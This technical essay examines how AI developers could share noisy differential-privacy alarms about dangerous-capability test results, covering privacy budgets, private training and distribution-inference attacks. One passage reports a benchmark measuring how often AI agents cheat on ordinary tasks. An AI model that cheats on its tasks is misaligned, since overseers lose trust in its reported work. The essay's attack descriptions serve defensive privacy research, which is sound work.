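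The sum applies to facts about the post itself, such as what its author wrote. Whether A trained on the post is a fact about A's corpus, and B's answers reveal nothing about it unless B's corpus or model depends on A's (own reasoning). A company that cares only about its own secrets could therefore be satisfied with its own budget while the post's author is poorly protected. The author is not a member of the group and has no way to learn the total.

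### What a question gives away

So far the accounting has covered what A's answers reveal about A. But a developer's questions can also reveal its results, if it uses those results to choose what to ask. Suppose B's model has just passed 131 items on the attack test. B wants to know whether it is alone, so it asks the other four developers about only that test, and they can guess why. If B asks whether A's count exceeds 131, it gives away its exact score. B's privacy budget doesn't include this leak, because B hasn't answered any questions.

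The leak is also unlimited in the formal sense. If B asks about a test only when its own count is at least 120, asking is equivalent to answering "above" without noise, and no finite ε covers an exact answer. In the earlier case, an insider at A used A's results to suggest questions for B. Here, B exposes its own result without anyone misbehaving, by asking what any worried developer would ask.

The safety commitments that make the scheme attractive also worsen this problem. Anthropic's promise to delay development applies only once it has a highly capable model, so it would have the most reason to ask about rivals' models when it has such a model of its own to keep secret.

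Vadhan and Wang remark that, in a computation among several parties, protecting each party against a coalition of all the others is equivalent to requiring that the party's entire strategy be a differentially private interactive mechanism. For developer B, that strategy includes every message it sends: its answers, its questions, its choice of partner, and its announcement that it has a new model to test. Running AboveThreshold correctly protects only the answers.

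Henzinger and colleagues worked out conditions under which a large mechanism built from smaller private ones loses no extra privacy. They call a variable "untainted" if it is the output of a private mechanism or if the program computed it only from other untainted variables. The first condition is that only untainted variables may determine when to produce an output, when to start a new private mechanism and which existing one to consult. Second, the outputs must come from untainted variables. Third, with the untainted variables held fixed, a small change in the raw data must change each private mechanism's input by a small enough amount.

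These conditions were written for a single piece of software, but B can apply them to itself as an organisation. B's raw scores are tainted, and so is any question it chooses by looking at them. Deciding to retrain based on an exact score breaks the third condition, as in the example of D's attack test.

Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) faced a similar difficulty in *Online Differentially Private Consistent Clustering*, where they designed an algorithm that groups data points as they arrive. The algorithm keeps a small sample of the raw points and runs a computationally intensive private step on it. The step needs repeating only when the sample has changed, but checking for a change would use sensitive data to decide when to act. The algorithm therefore keeps a noisy private count of the sample's size and repeats the step only when that count has grown enough.

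B could do the same with its own threshold answers. If it has broadcast "above" on the attack test, it may ask others about that test, since they learn nothing new from the question. If it has broadcast "below", it must choose its questions as though that were all it knew, even when its staff can see that the true count is 131 and that the noise produced a false answer. This is hard for staff whose job is to worry about such a count. B has a motive to comply, since the secret at risk is mainly its own, but nobody outside B can check that it has.

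With a schedule, B's staff would not have to make that choice. The group could agree that on the first day of each month every developer answers the same 25 threshold questions and broadcasts the results. That makes 125 questions a month, and none reveals which developer wanted the answer. But if every question is on the schedule, the group no longer needs adaptive questioning. For a fixed list of tests with separate items, ordinary Laplace noise on each count is more accurate than the sparse vector technique.

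The schedule can keep some adaptivity if it includes public rules for follow-up questions. For example, if any developer answers "above" on finding software flaws, everyone must then answer about turning flaws into attacks, first at 120 items and then at 150. Each follow-up question is untainted because it depends only on broadcast answers. The group still needs a mechanism that can handle questions it has not listed in advance, and developers can't pursue a suspicion the rules don't cover.

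The group could appoint a neutral questioner to pursue such suspicions. This person or organisation would see the broadcast answers, hold none of the developers' raw results and decide what to ask next. The neutral auditor considered earlier could not take this role, because it reads everyone's exact scores and its questions would be influenced by them. The questioner also could not simply pass on developers' requests, because in a group of only five, the others would learn even from an anonymous request about attack tests that one of their four rivals is worried about them. The questioner would have to draw its ideas from public research, security incidents and the broadcast answers, so it might miss the question that B, knowing its own score, would have asked first.

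## Whose data is protected: test items, a training record or the whole training set

Each ε in these totals applies to one protected unit, such as the result on one test item. The theorem covers a unit only if the data holder knows the maximum amount that unit can change a score. This limit is small and easy to prove for a test item, but nobody knows the limit for a training record. The limit for a whole training set is the full range of the score.

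### One test item

The sensitivity of 1 used so far also applies to replacing a test item, because the count still changes by at most one if the evaluator swaps item 57 for a different question. A's answers therefore reveal little about the wording of any single item, which matters if B wrote the test and the other partners hear the results. A will still see the items unless the test runs in an enclave.

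Related items get weaker protection. If ten items all test the same laboratory technique, learning it may change a model's results on all ten from fail to pass. The limit on what an observer can learn about whether the model knows the technique is then 10ε rather than ε.

Protecting individual test items gives training data almost no protection. Suppose one web page explains the answers to 30 of the virology items, and A's model passes 95 items if it was not trained on the page and 125 if it was. At ε = 1 and a threshold of 120, AboveThreshold answers "above" about 0.13% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second, so an "above" is about 640 times as likely if A trained on the page (own calculation). This is consistent with the mechanism's guarantee, which limits the effect of one changed item to a factor of 2.72, because the page changed the results on 30 items.

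### One training record

To protect that page, A would have to know the most that any one record could change any score. This limit, called the sensitivity, must hold for every possible record and every possible corpus. Most records in a corpus of trillions of words probably change no score, but sensitivity depends on the worst case, and a page containing a test's answer key could change a score substantially.

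Nobody has proved a useful limit on one record's effect in ordinary training. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that private training imposes a limit by reducing each record's influence, rather than deriving one. A could try to measure a record's effect by retraining without it, but it can't do this for billions of records. The largest change it found would also depend on its training data, so using it to set the noise could leak information about that data.

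Without a proved limit on one record's effect, A has to assume that a single record could take its model from failing every item to passing every item. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sensitivity is then 1, and at ε = 1 the combined noise in AboveThreshold has a standard deviation of about 6.3, equivalent to more than 1,200 items on a 200-item test. The alarm would be useless, because it would return "above" 45% of the time for a model that failed every item and 53% of the time for one that passed every item (own calculation).

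The earlier totals for training records, such as ε = 5 for a forum post that all five developers had collected, therefore hold only if each developer adds this much noise or limits a record's influence in some other way.

### Models trained privately from the start

The usual way to limit that influence is to add the noise during training. The standard method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), repeats four steps:

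1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, compute the gradient, which is the change to the model's weights that would make it predict that example better. Shrink the gradient if it is longer than a fixed limit.
3. Add up the gradients and add random noise scaled to the limit.
4. Update the weights with the noisy total.

No example can change the total by more than the limit in any step, and composition rules add up the privacy loss over all steps.

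If A trained its model this way, every score is post-processing of a private output, so A could publish exact scores on all 25 tests and answer any number of follow-up questions without further privacy loss for any training record. The developers would then not need the sparse vector technique to protect training records, though they might still want it to protect test items.

The scores count as post-processing only if A computes them without going back to the corpus. To keep the test fair, A might search its corpus for test items and drop any it finds from the test, but the score would then depend on the raw corpus again. Removing the matching training records is safer, because whether a record stays depends only on that record and the test (own reasoning).

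The main example of private training at scale is VaultGemma, an open model from Google with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 518,000 sequences in a typical batch. The batches were this large to make the noise in each step smaller relative to the combined signal from the examples.

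At ε = 2, someone who starts at even odds about whether a particular sequence was in the training data could become at most 88% sure (own calculation). But a document may get less protection than a sequence. An article of 5,000 tokens fills at least five sequences, so adding up their ε values gives a total of 10 or more. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. A short document with seven copies would have a total ε of 14, which allows an output's probability to change by a factor of about 1.2 million (own calculations).

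Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact if many sequences contain relevant information. A trade secret that A has written up in hundreds of internal documents would therefore get little protection from this unit.

Private training also makes the model less capable. The table uses the VaultGemma Team's figures to compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size.

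| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 |

Sinha and McKenna put VaultGemma's usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier. The gap is especially wide on TriviaQA, and other research also finds that private training makes facts hard to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On recent science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have been trained on those Wikipedia articles, scored 39.1%.

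In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each fact appeared. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. This matters for dangerous-capability tests because a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, measures knowledge that few documents contain. A developer that trained with differential privacy would protect its records partly by preventing the model from learning that knowledge (own reasoning).

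No language model larger than VaultGemma and trained privately from the start seems to have appeared by late 2026. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example, as did a June 2026 Google talk that focused on private fine-tuning, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues). A trillion-parameter model has about a thousand times as many parameters as VaultGemma, so the five developers could not adopt its method for their newest models without losing a great deal of capability.

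### Protecting only the sensitive part

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A could train its main model normally and use DP-SGD only when fine-tuning on a dataset such as a licensed collection of virology notes. Computing any score would then be post-processing with respect to those notes, but the rest of the corpus would have no formal protection.

Here too, privacy can cancel out the benefit of the data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that appeared after its original training. Fine-tuning without privacy raised the share of supported claims about those topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning.

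In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) argue that a whole record is often the wrong unit to protect. Usually only a particular piece of text in a record, such as an email, is sensitive, and the same text may appear in many records. They call a secret confidential if training would have been nearly as likely to produce the same model with a blank marker in the secret's place.

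Their method removes repeated sentences and blanks out text that a detector flags as sensitive. It then trains the model normally on sentences that a stricter detector classifies as safe, and with DP-SGD on the rest. In tests on two sets of customer-service dialogues, models trained this way predicted text almost as well as normally trained ones.

This would suit a developer that wanted to hide a few passwords or customer names. It would work less well for a collection of virology notes, because the notes are valuable as a whole and A would have to identify every sensitive passage in them. Any passage that both detectors missed would go into ordinary training.

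### Splitting the data among many models

A can also limit a record's influence without adding noise to training. It divides the corpus into m separate parts, trains one model on each, runs the same test on all the models and counts how many cross the alarm threshold. Each record belongs to only one part, so it can change only one model and move the count by at most 1, however much it changes that model.

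This approach is called sample and aggregate. Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta combined it with the sparse vector technique in 2018 to answer classification questions, with almost no privacy loss from questions on which the models agreed. A could likewise run AboveThreshold on the number of models that cross, with m/2 as the threshold, and B would hear "above" if most of the models seemed to have crossed.

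The difficulty is the number of models. The standard accuracy guarantee for AboveThreshold says that all k answers are correct with probability at least 1 − β if every count is at least

α = 8(ln k + ln(2/β))/ε

away from the threshold. For 100 questions, 95% confidence and ε = 1, α is about 66. If the models always agree, every count is either 0 or m and lies m/2 from the threshold, so A needs about 130 models. If only 80% of them agree, it needs about 220. The guarantee is cautious, and calculating the error from the exact noise distributions reduces the first figure to about 60 (own calculations).

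The amount of computing may be tolerable, because each model trains on only a small part of the data. But the result is much harder to use, because the models are likely to be far weaker than the one A plans to release. If A had a corpus as large as VaultGemma's, with 13 trillion tokens, each of 130 models would train on 100 billion. They could all fail a test that the planned release passes, and B would then receive an answer that protects A's data well but is wrong about the model being released.

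The method makes more sense if A wants to protect only its licensed virology notes. A could train one base model without them, make 130 copies and fine-tune each on a different 130th of the notes. An "above" would be strong evidence of danger because even a small part of the notes was enough, but a "below" would be only weak evidence that a model trained on all of them is safe. A would have to remove duplicates first, because a note that appeared in seven parts could change seven models (own reasoning).

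### The whole training set

A developer may care less about protecting any one record than about hiding facts about its whole corpus, such as how much virology it contains or which publishers supplied it. To protect those facts, A would have to treat any two training sets as neighbours. The definition of differential privacy then limits how accurate an alarm can be, whatever mechanism produces it.

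Let D be a training set that leads to a dangerous model and H one that leads to a harmless model. Since they count as neighbours, pure differential privacy requires

Pr[above | D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[above | H].

The rate of true alarms is therefore at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms. The same rule applies to the answer "below" with D and H exchanged. If A makes both kinds of error at the same rate r, then 1 − r ≤ e^ε · r, so its accuracy is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table shows the resulting limits for a single answer (own calculations).

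| ε | Highest accuracy with equal error rates | Highest true-alarm rate if 1% of harmless models cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

At ε = 1, a group that accepted false alarms on only 1% of harmless models would miss at least 97% of dangerous ones. If A had to divide a total of ε = 1 equally among separate answers on 25 tests, each answer could be right at most 51% of the time.

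Raising ε to 5 makes a single alarm reliable but gives up the secrecy. A partner that started at even odds between D and H could then become 99.3% sure which one A had used, because an accurate alarm is also accurate evidence of which kind of corpus produced the model. Better-designed noise can't prevent this, so a group that wants dependable alarms has to accept that they will reveal something about the training set as a whole.

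A could hide one chosen property of its corpus and leave the rest unprotected. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) develops mechanisms for this. In one experiment, an attacker used published statistics to guess whether 45% or 55% of the people in a dataset had a certain income property. The attacker was right 75% of the time without a defence and close to 50% of the time with the mechanisms at ε = 0.1.

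Whether this helps A depends on how strongly the hidden property affects the score. If doubling the share of virology text in the corpus moves the count from 117 to 119, modest noise could hide the difference and still give a clear alarm at 160. If it moves the count from 90 to 150, noise large enough to hide the share would also hide the crossing. Before setting the noise, A would have to learn this relationship by training models on different data mixtures (own reasoning).

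### Whether an alarm really gives away training data

The limits so far describe the worst case. Experiments can show how much a partner could learn in practice from a yes-or-no answer about a score, and some researchers have tested a very similar attack. Membership inference means trying to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, while property inference, or distribution inference, means trying to find out what the data was like overall.

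The closest match to the developers' case is the Threshold Test, which Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, introduced as a cheap form of distribution inference. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether women make up half or a fifth of the people in a training set. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects similar data and makes training sets with each of the two proportions.
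2. It trains 50 models of its own on each kind of set.
3. It finds the test data on which the two groups of models differ most in accuracy, and the accuracy level that best separates them.
4. It checks whether the victim's model reaches that level on the same test data, and guesses accordingly.

Only the last step involves the victim, and it needs just one "above" or "below". B could ask A exactly this question.

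Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, tried the attack on 12 combinations of task and hidden property. In ten, it was right between 50% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two exceptions used X-ray images of hands. In one, the attack could tell a training set that was half female from one that was a fifth female 90% of the time. In the other, the researchers swapped the task and the property, so that the model predicted sex and the attack inferred the share of younger patients, and the attack was right 96% of the time.

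Suri and Evans also measure such leaks by the number of records that an attacker would have to draw from the training distribution to guess equally well. For the two X-ray results, that number is about two and about four. So even the successful attacks revealed no more than a few sampled records would have, although a few records are enough to distinguish two very different mixtures.

Accuracy scores also revealed much less than fuller access to the model. A new attack by Suri and colleagues compared the model's detailed predictions with those of the attacker's own models. It was right 90% of the time on the income data, compared with only 50% for the Threshold Test. This supports sharing alarm crossings rather than access to the model.

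The threshold attack could be harder against A for two reasons. The models in these experiments were small classifiers, so the attacker could train dozens of close copies, but B can't train 100 copies of a leading language model. B also doesn't know A's architecture or the rest of its data, and Suri and colleagues found that their stronger attack became less accurate when the attacker's models differed too much from the victim's. The attack could also be easier in some ways, because the five developers know far more about training such models than an ordinary attacker would, and a dangerous-capability test measures a skill that depends closely on the data in question.

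Property inference works on language models, but the published attacks use text rather than scores. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors. They prompted each model to write many similar conversations and counted how many involved a woman or a particular type of illness. The proportions in the generated text were often close to those in the training data.

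Once A releases its model, B can run this kind of attack through the public interface, so B learns little more from an old alarm. The alarm matters more before release, when B has no other access.

Private training would not solve this problem, because it hides individual records but leaves overall patterns visible. Suri and colleagues found that private training gave little protection against distribution inference. Changing the proportions in the training data worked much better when the developer knew which property to hide. For A, that would mean adding or removing virology text, which could change the capability the alarm is meant to report.

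*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a defence that leaves the training data unchanged. The researchers gave the model extra training so that its generated text would show a chosen proportion, such as equal numbers of men and women. That could mislead an attacker who reads the model's output. It would not hide a high virology score unless it also made the model worse at virology (own reasoning).

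A truthful alarm result might reveal something about A's training data. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A does or does not have a specialised virology collection. B expects a model trained on such a collection to cross the threshold 80% of the time, and a model without one to cross it 40% of the time, because a bigger model or better training could have the same effect. An "above" then raises B's estimate that A has the collection from 50% to 67%, and a "below" lowers it to 25% (own illustration). Either result leaks some information but leaves B uncertain, and B could learn as much from a job advertisement for virologists.

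The leak is much more precise if B designs the test to expose the data. Suppose B writes 200 questions whose answers appear only in one publisher's subscription database. A model trained on the database passes 140 of them, and a model not trained on it passes 20. At ε = 1, AboveThreshold would answer "above" more than 99% of the time for the first model and almost never for the second (own calculation). The noise still protects each item's result, as the theorem guarantees, but the answer shows whether A trained on the database, which a publisher considering a copyright claim would very much want to know.

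Adaptive questions make this attack easier. If B can ask about any subset of an existing test, it may not need to write a new one. It could pick the 40 items that depend on a single source and set a threshold to suit them. A could refuse questions about small subsets and accept only tests that all five developers had approved, with items drawn from many sources. That would block the most obvious versions of the attack, but it relies on people's judgement of what a test might reveal, and ε does not measure how good that judgement is.

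## Are noisy alarms accurate enough, and are crossings rare enough?

The sparse vector technique suits test items better than training data, because adding or removing one item changes a count of passes by at most 1. A can therefore protect every item with moderate noise. But the alarms will be of little use if the noise is large compared with the number of test items, or if so many answers come out "above" that A has to add much more noise.

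### How far a score must be from the threshold

The accuracy guarantee used to set the number of models in the sample-and-aggregate method also applies to counts of passed items. For 100 questions, 95% confidence and ε = 1, it requires every count to be at least about 66 items from the threshold. That is 22 percentage points on a 300-item test, so with an alarm threshold of 60% the guarantee covers only scores below 38% or above 82%. On a 5,000-item test, the distance is 1.3 points. Asking 10,000 questions instead of 100 raises the distance only to 103 items (own calculation).

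This bound is conservative, and Barthe and colleagues prove a tighter one for adaptive questions. Laplace noise of scale b is larger than b·t with probability e^(−t). A run of k questions needs k + 1 draws of noise, one for the threshold and one for each count, and the proof allows each draw a failure probability of β/(k + 1), where β is the accepted chance of any wrong answer (5% here). With t = ln((k + 1)/β), the threshold noise stays within 2t/ε and the noise on each count within 4t/ε. The answers are then correct for every count at least

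6 ln((k + 1)/β)/ε

items from the threshold, which is 46 items instead of 66. Even this allows for the largest threshold noise and the largest count noise occurring together. Working from the exact distributions reduces the distance to about 29 items (own calculation).

| Distance or error at ε = 1 | Items | On 300 items | On 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard guarantee, 100 questions | 66 | 22 points | 1.3 points |
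| Barthe and colleagues, 100 questions | 46 | 15 points | 0.9 points |
| Exact noise distributions, 100 questions | 29 | 10 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard deviation of the noise in one comparison | 6.3 | 2.1 points | 0.1 points |

The last row is the fairest measure of how much accuracy a single answer loses to the privacy noise. Test scores already contain sampling error, because another 300 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different result. For a model that passes about half the items, this error has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points on a 300-item test, and the privacy noise raises the total to 3.6 points. At ε = 1, the privacy noise is smaller than the sampling error on any test with more than about 160 items (own calculations).

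### The length of real tests

Changes in how a company runs a test can shift scores more than this noise does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from Anthropic's updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks multiple-choice questions with images. The update moved Claude Opus 5 from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Both changes are larger than the typical privacy noise on 300 items.

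Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the same test. Anthropic uses the human expert average, 22.1%, as its mark of notable capability. On a 300-item test, that gap would be about 108 items, and AboveThreshold would almost never miss it.

Other tests are far too short for noisy alarms to be accurate. In one of Anthropic's, a model has to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens, and the fragments must get past the screening used by gene synthesis companies. The lowest level of concern requires success on all ten, and Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one. If A ran AboveThreshold on the number of successes at ε = 1, a model with one success would set off a false alarm about 7% of the time. A model with a perfect score would set off a true alarm only half the time, because its score would equal the threshold and the noise is as likely to lower the result as to raise it (own calculations).

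Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It tests behaviour rather than dangerous capability, but it shows the same difficulty. In November 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and the typical noise on a test of 25 scenarios is larger than that difference.

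| Test | Items | Weight of one item | Typical noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening (Anthropic) | 10 | 10 points | 63 points |
| Browser-engine flaws (OpenAI) | 20 | 5 points | 32 points |
| Cheating by agents (Gray Swan) | 25 | 4 points | 25 points |
| The five developers' tests | 200 | 0.5 points | 3.2 points |

(The last column is the standard deviation for one comparison, by own calculation.)

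Some results are not counts of items. Anthropic scores two long virology tasks from start to finish and sets the mark for notable capability at 0.80. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Before A could add noise to such a score, it would have to prove how much one part of the task could change the score. On a 300-item test, a lead of 0.01 would be three items, and AboveThreshold would wrongly return "below" about 28% of the time (own calculation).

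Expert ratings are harder still. Two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. If A averaged three such ratings, one expert could move the average by 1.3, and the noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 8, twice the scale's full range (own calculation).

A could choose a larger ε for short tests. At ε = 5, the typical noise on 25 items falls from 25 points to 5, but changing one item could change the probability of an answer by a factor of 148. Some evaluators might accept this weaker protection. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but publishes exact scores.

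### Missed alarms and false alarms

A model exactly at the alarm threshold gets an "above" answer only half the time, however long the test is. The group can reduce these misses by lowering the trigger (the count at which the mechanism responds) without changing the official threshold. The table shows the effect on the developers' 200-item test with a threshold of 120 and ε = 1 (own calculations).

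| Trigger | Model passes 120 but gets "below" | Model passes 110 but gets "above" | Model passes 100 but gets "above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 109 | 4% | 58% | 7% |
| 103 | 1% | 89% | 28% |

These rates are for one question, and false alarms accumulate over a run. Suppose A's model passes 100 items on each of 24 tests, and B asks about all of them before reaching the one test with a real crossing. The chance of a false alarm before that test is about 10% with a trigger of 120 and about 70% with a trigger of 109 (own calculation). AboveThreshold stops at its first "above", so with the lower trigger a false alarm would usually end the run before B heard about the real crossing.

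If an alarm only prompts a closer look, the group may prefer many false alarms to one missed crossing. Companies already take this approach. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has passed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, so it treats its recent models as if they have. OpenAI announced a possible change in risk when it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities".

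A cautious trigger produces more positive answers, so A has to allow for more of them. That requires more noise, and then an even lower trigger to keep the same protection against misses. Longer tests avoid this problem, because on a 2,000-item test, lowering the trigger by 17 items moves it less than one percentage point.

### Which thresholds models had reached by late 2026

The technique saves the most when nearly all answers are "below", but the leading companies' recent findings do not fit that pattern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had already rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary of Google's document, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical capability level.

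| Threshold | Model | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Company treats it as reached | Anthropic |
| Replacing rare experts in developing novel weapons | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed | Anthropic |
| Automated research | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed in September | Anthropic |
| Cybersecurity, High | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reached | OpenAI |
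| Cybersecurity, Critical | GPT-6 Astra | Reached | OpenAI |
| Cyberattack, alert threshold | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reached | ConductAtlas |
| Cyberattack, critical capability level | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not reached | ConductAtlas |

The finding on automated research changed when Anthropic said, in a securities filing of 10 November 2026, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. That leaves two of the seven thresholds uncrossed.

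These are company judgements, which a threshold on a test score can't reproduce. For example, one of the two ways to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold is to plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. But individual test scores show a similar pattern. Three of the four automated results that Anthropic reports for known biological weapons exceed its marks for notable capability, and the DNA test falls short.

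A high score also doesn't always show the capability that the threshold was meant to detect. Without its safeguards, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. A partner told only that the score was above the threshold would not know about either problem.

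### Why positives recur

Once one model has crossed a threshold, its successors usually cross it too. In 2025, Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out dangerous help with such weapons and had released the model under stricter safeguards known as ASL-3. Anthropic applied the same standard to Claude Opus 4.5 and has treated later models, up to Mythos 5.1, as reaching the corresponding threshold in its current policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the next general-access model also has strong biology safeguards.

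Smaller models eventually cross the thresholds too. According to TokenFeed, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's fast models to reach the High level in both cybersecurity and biology. A group that asked about every new model would therefore get the same alarms repeatedly.

Companies can make crossings somewhat rarer again by adding higher thresholds. METR quotes a rule in the European Union's code of practice that requires at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached. Questions about the highest tier would then usually get the answer "below", but questions about lower tiers would still get "above".

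Other changes add lower thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) updated an earlier post in April 2026 to introduce "tracked capability levels". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these prompt an assessment and a response before a model reaches a critical level. They would warn developers earlier, but probably also more often.

### What repeated alarms cost

If A allows ten positive answers instead of one and keeps the total privacy budget at ε = 1, the equal-split version by Lyu and colleagues adds noise of scale 40 to each count. On a 300-item test, this noise alone has a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. The version designed for pass counts, used with the best budget split, reduces the combined noise to about 6 points (own calculations). That might be accurate enough to flag a model far above the threshold, but not to give an early warning.

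Bastian, Dette and Dunsche (2025) report a much larger privacy loss in a comparison in *Differentially Private Testing for Relevant Dependencies in High Dimensions*. They looked for the most strongly related pairs among 250 variables, using data on 250 people, and asked one threshold question about each of the 31,125 pairs. Every pair had a score between −1 and 1, which one person's data could change by up to 0.032. With noise of size 0.01, small enough for good statistical results, the bound on the privacy loss was ε = 449.5 at δ = 1/250. With noise of size 0.1, the bound was ε = 24.2.

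The first figure illustrates the danger of too little noise more than the effect of many alarms. The calculation allowed only about ten positives, and the noise was less than a third of the amount by which one person could change a score. By the same formula, even one positive would give a bound of about 54 (own calculation). For A, the equivalent would be to hide a count of passed items with noise of about a third of an item.

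Bastian and colleagues propose a different method, which they report works well even at ε of about 1. It ranks the scores and privately chooses a wide gap between neighbouring ones. It then adds noise to the gap's width and checks that one person's data could not change which pairs lie above the gap. If the gap passes, the method names those pairs, or a random selection if there are too many. The privacy loss does not depend on how many pairs stand out. However, the method names no pairs if there is no clear gap.

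A could adapt the check to a fixed alarm threshold (own suggestion). The adapted check would find the count closest to the threshold and add noise to the distance between them. At ε = 1 and δ of about one in a million, a noisy distance of more than about 14 items would let A publish exact answers for all 25 tests, however many crossed. But a single count near the threshold, such as 118, would usually stop A from publishing any of them. The method also has a δ above zero, which can cause problems when developers retrain.

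### Storing answers and retiring tests

A simpler remedy is to stop asking questions whose answers the group already knows. A can reuse its stored answers about the same model. For a new model, the group could assume that a test already crossed would come out "above" again and drop it from the list. This decision depends only on an answer A has already broadcast, so it uses no privacy budget either.

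The presumption can become outdated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. A result that raised an alarm under an old definition might not raise one under the new definition. A developer might also remove dangerous material from its training data, so that its next model falls below the threshold. The group would need a rule for reopening a test, and a fresh privacy budget each time it did so.

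Replacing a retired test with a harder one is better if all the harder test's items are new. The new test then starts with its full budget, because the old answers revealed nothing about those items. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA test for a different reason. It doubts whether success on the test means that the designs would work biologically.

Retirement makes a large difference over several models. Suppose A runs the same 25 tests on ten successive versions, and the first version crosses six thresholds. If every later version crosses the same six, A gives 60 positive answers. An item may stay on a test for all ten versions, so A has to add up what all these answers reveal about it. The table keeps that total at ε = 1 and assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one item (own calculations).

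| Method over ten versions | Combined noise, in items |
|---|---|
| One run for all tests, answering every repeated alarm | 93 |
| One run for all tests, retiring each test after its first alarm | 13 |
| A separate run for each test, ending at its first alarm | 4 |
| A separate noisy count for each test and version | 14 |

All four figures are standard deviations, and the first three use the least noisy version for pass counts. The separate runs work best because an item on one test is not used in the other 24 runs. AboveThreshold satisfies pure differential privacy, so this still holds when the model changes, provided A does not use its exact scores to decide when to retrain. The number of tests that cross no longer matters, because each run needs at most one alarm, which may come at any version.

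This advantage disappears if tests share items or if B asks about subsets of items that span several tests. Items shared among developers also require more noise, for the same reason as a web page that appears in several training sets. If all five developers used the same test, the noise would rise from 4 items to 20, or ten percentage points on a 200-item test (own calculation).

### Charging each item for its own alarms

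The variant by Kaplan and colleagues that avoids a cutoff applies the same principle to questions that overlap. Its tradeoff between privacy and accuracy depends on the largest number of alarms to which any one record contributes, which they call k*. A dataset can produce thousands of alarms and still have a small k*. In one of their examples, the number of alarms grows roughly in line with the number of users, but no user contributes to more than three.

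Besides deleting each record after k contributions, the algorithm adds two fresh draws of noise to every count, one large and one small, and limits how far the small one can raise the result. Unlike AboveThreshold, it adds no noise to the threshold. The proof starts from the large noise and divides the "below" answers into two groups. In some rounds, the count plus the large noise is so far below the threshold that the small noise could not change the answer, with or without the record. Those rounds reveal nothing about the record. In rounds closer to the threshold, the record loses some privacy, but each such round also had a real chance of producing an "above", so the record is unlikely to go through many of them before it reaches k contributions. Once the algorithm deletes the record, the two neighbouring datasets are identical.

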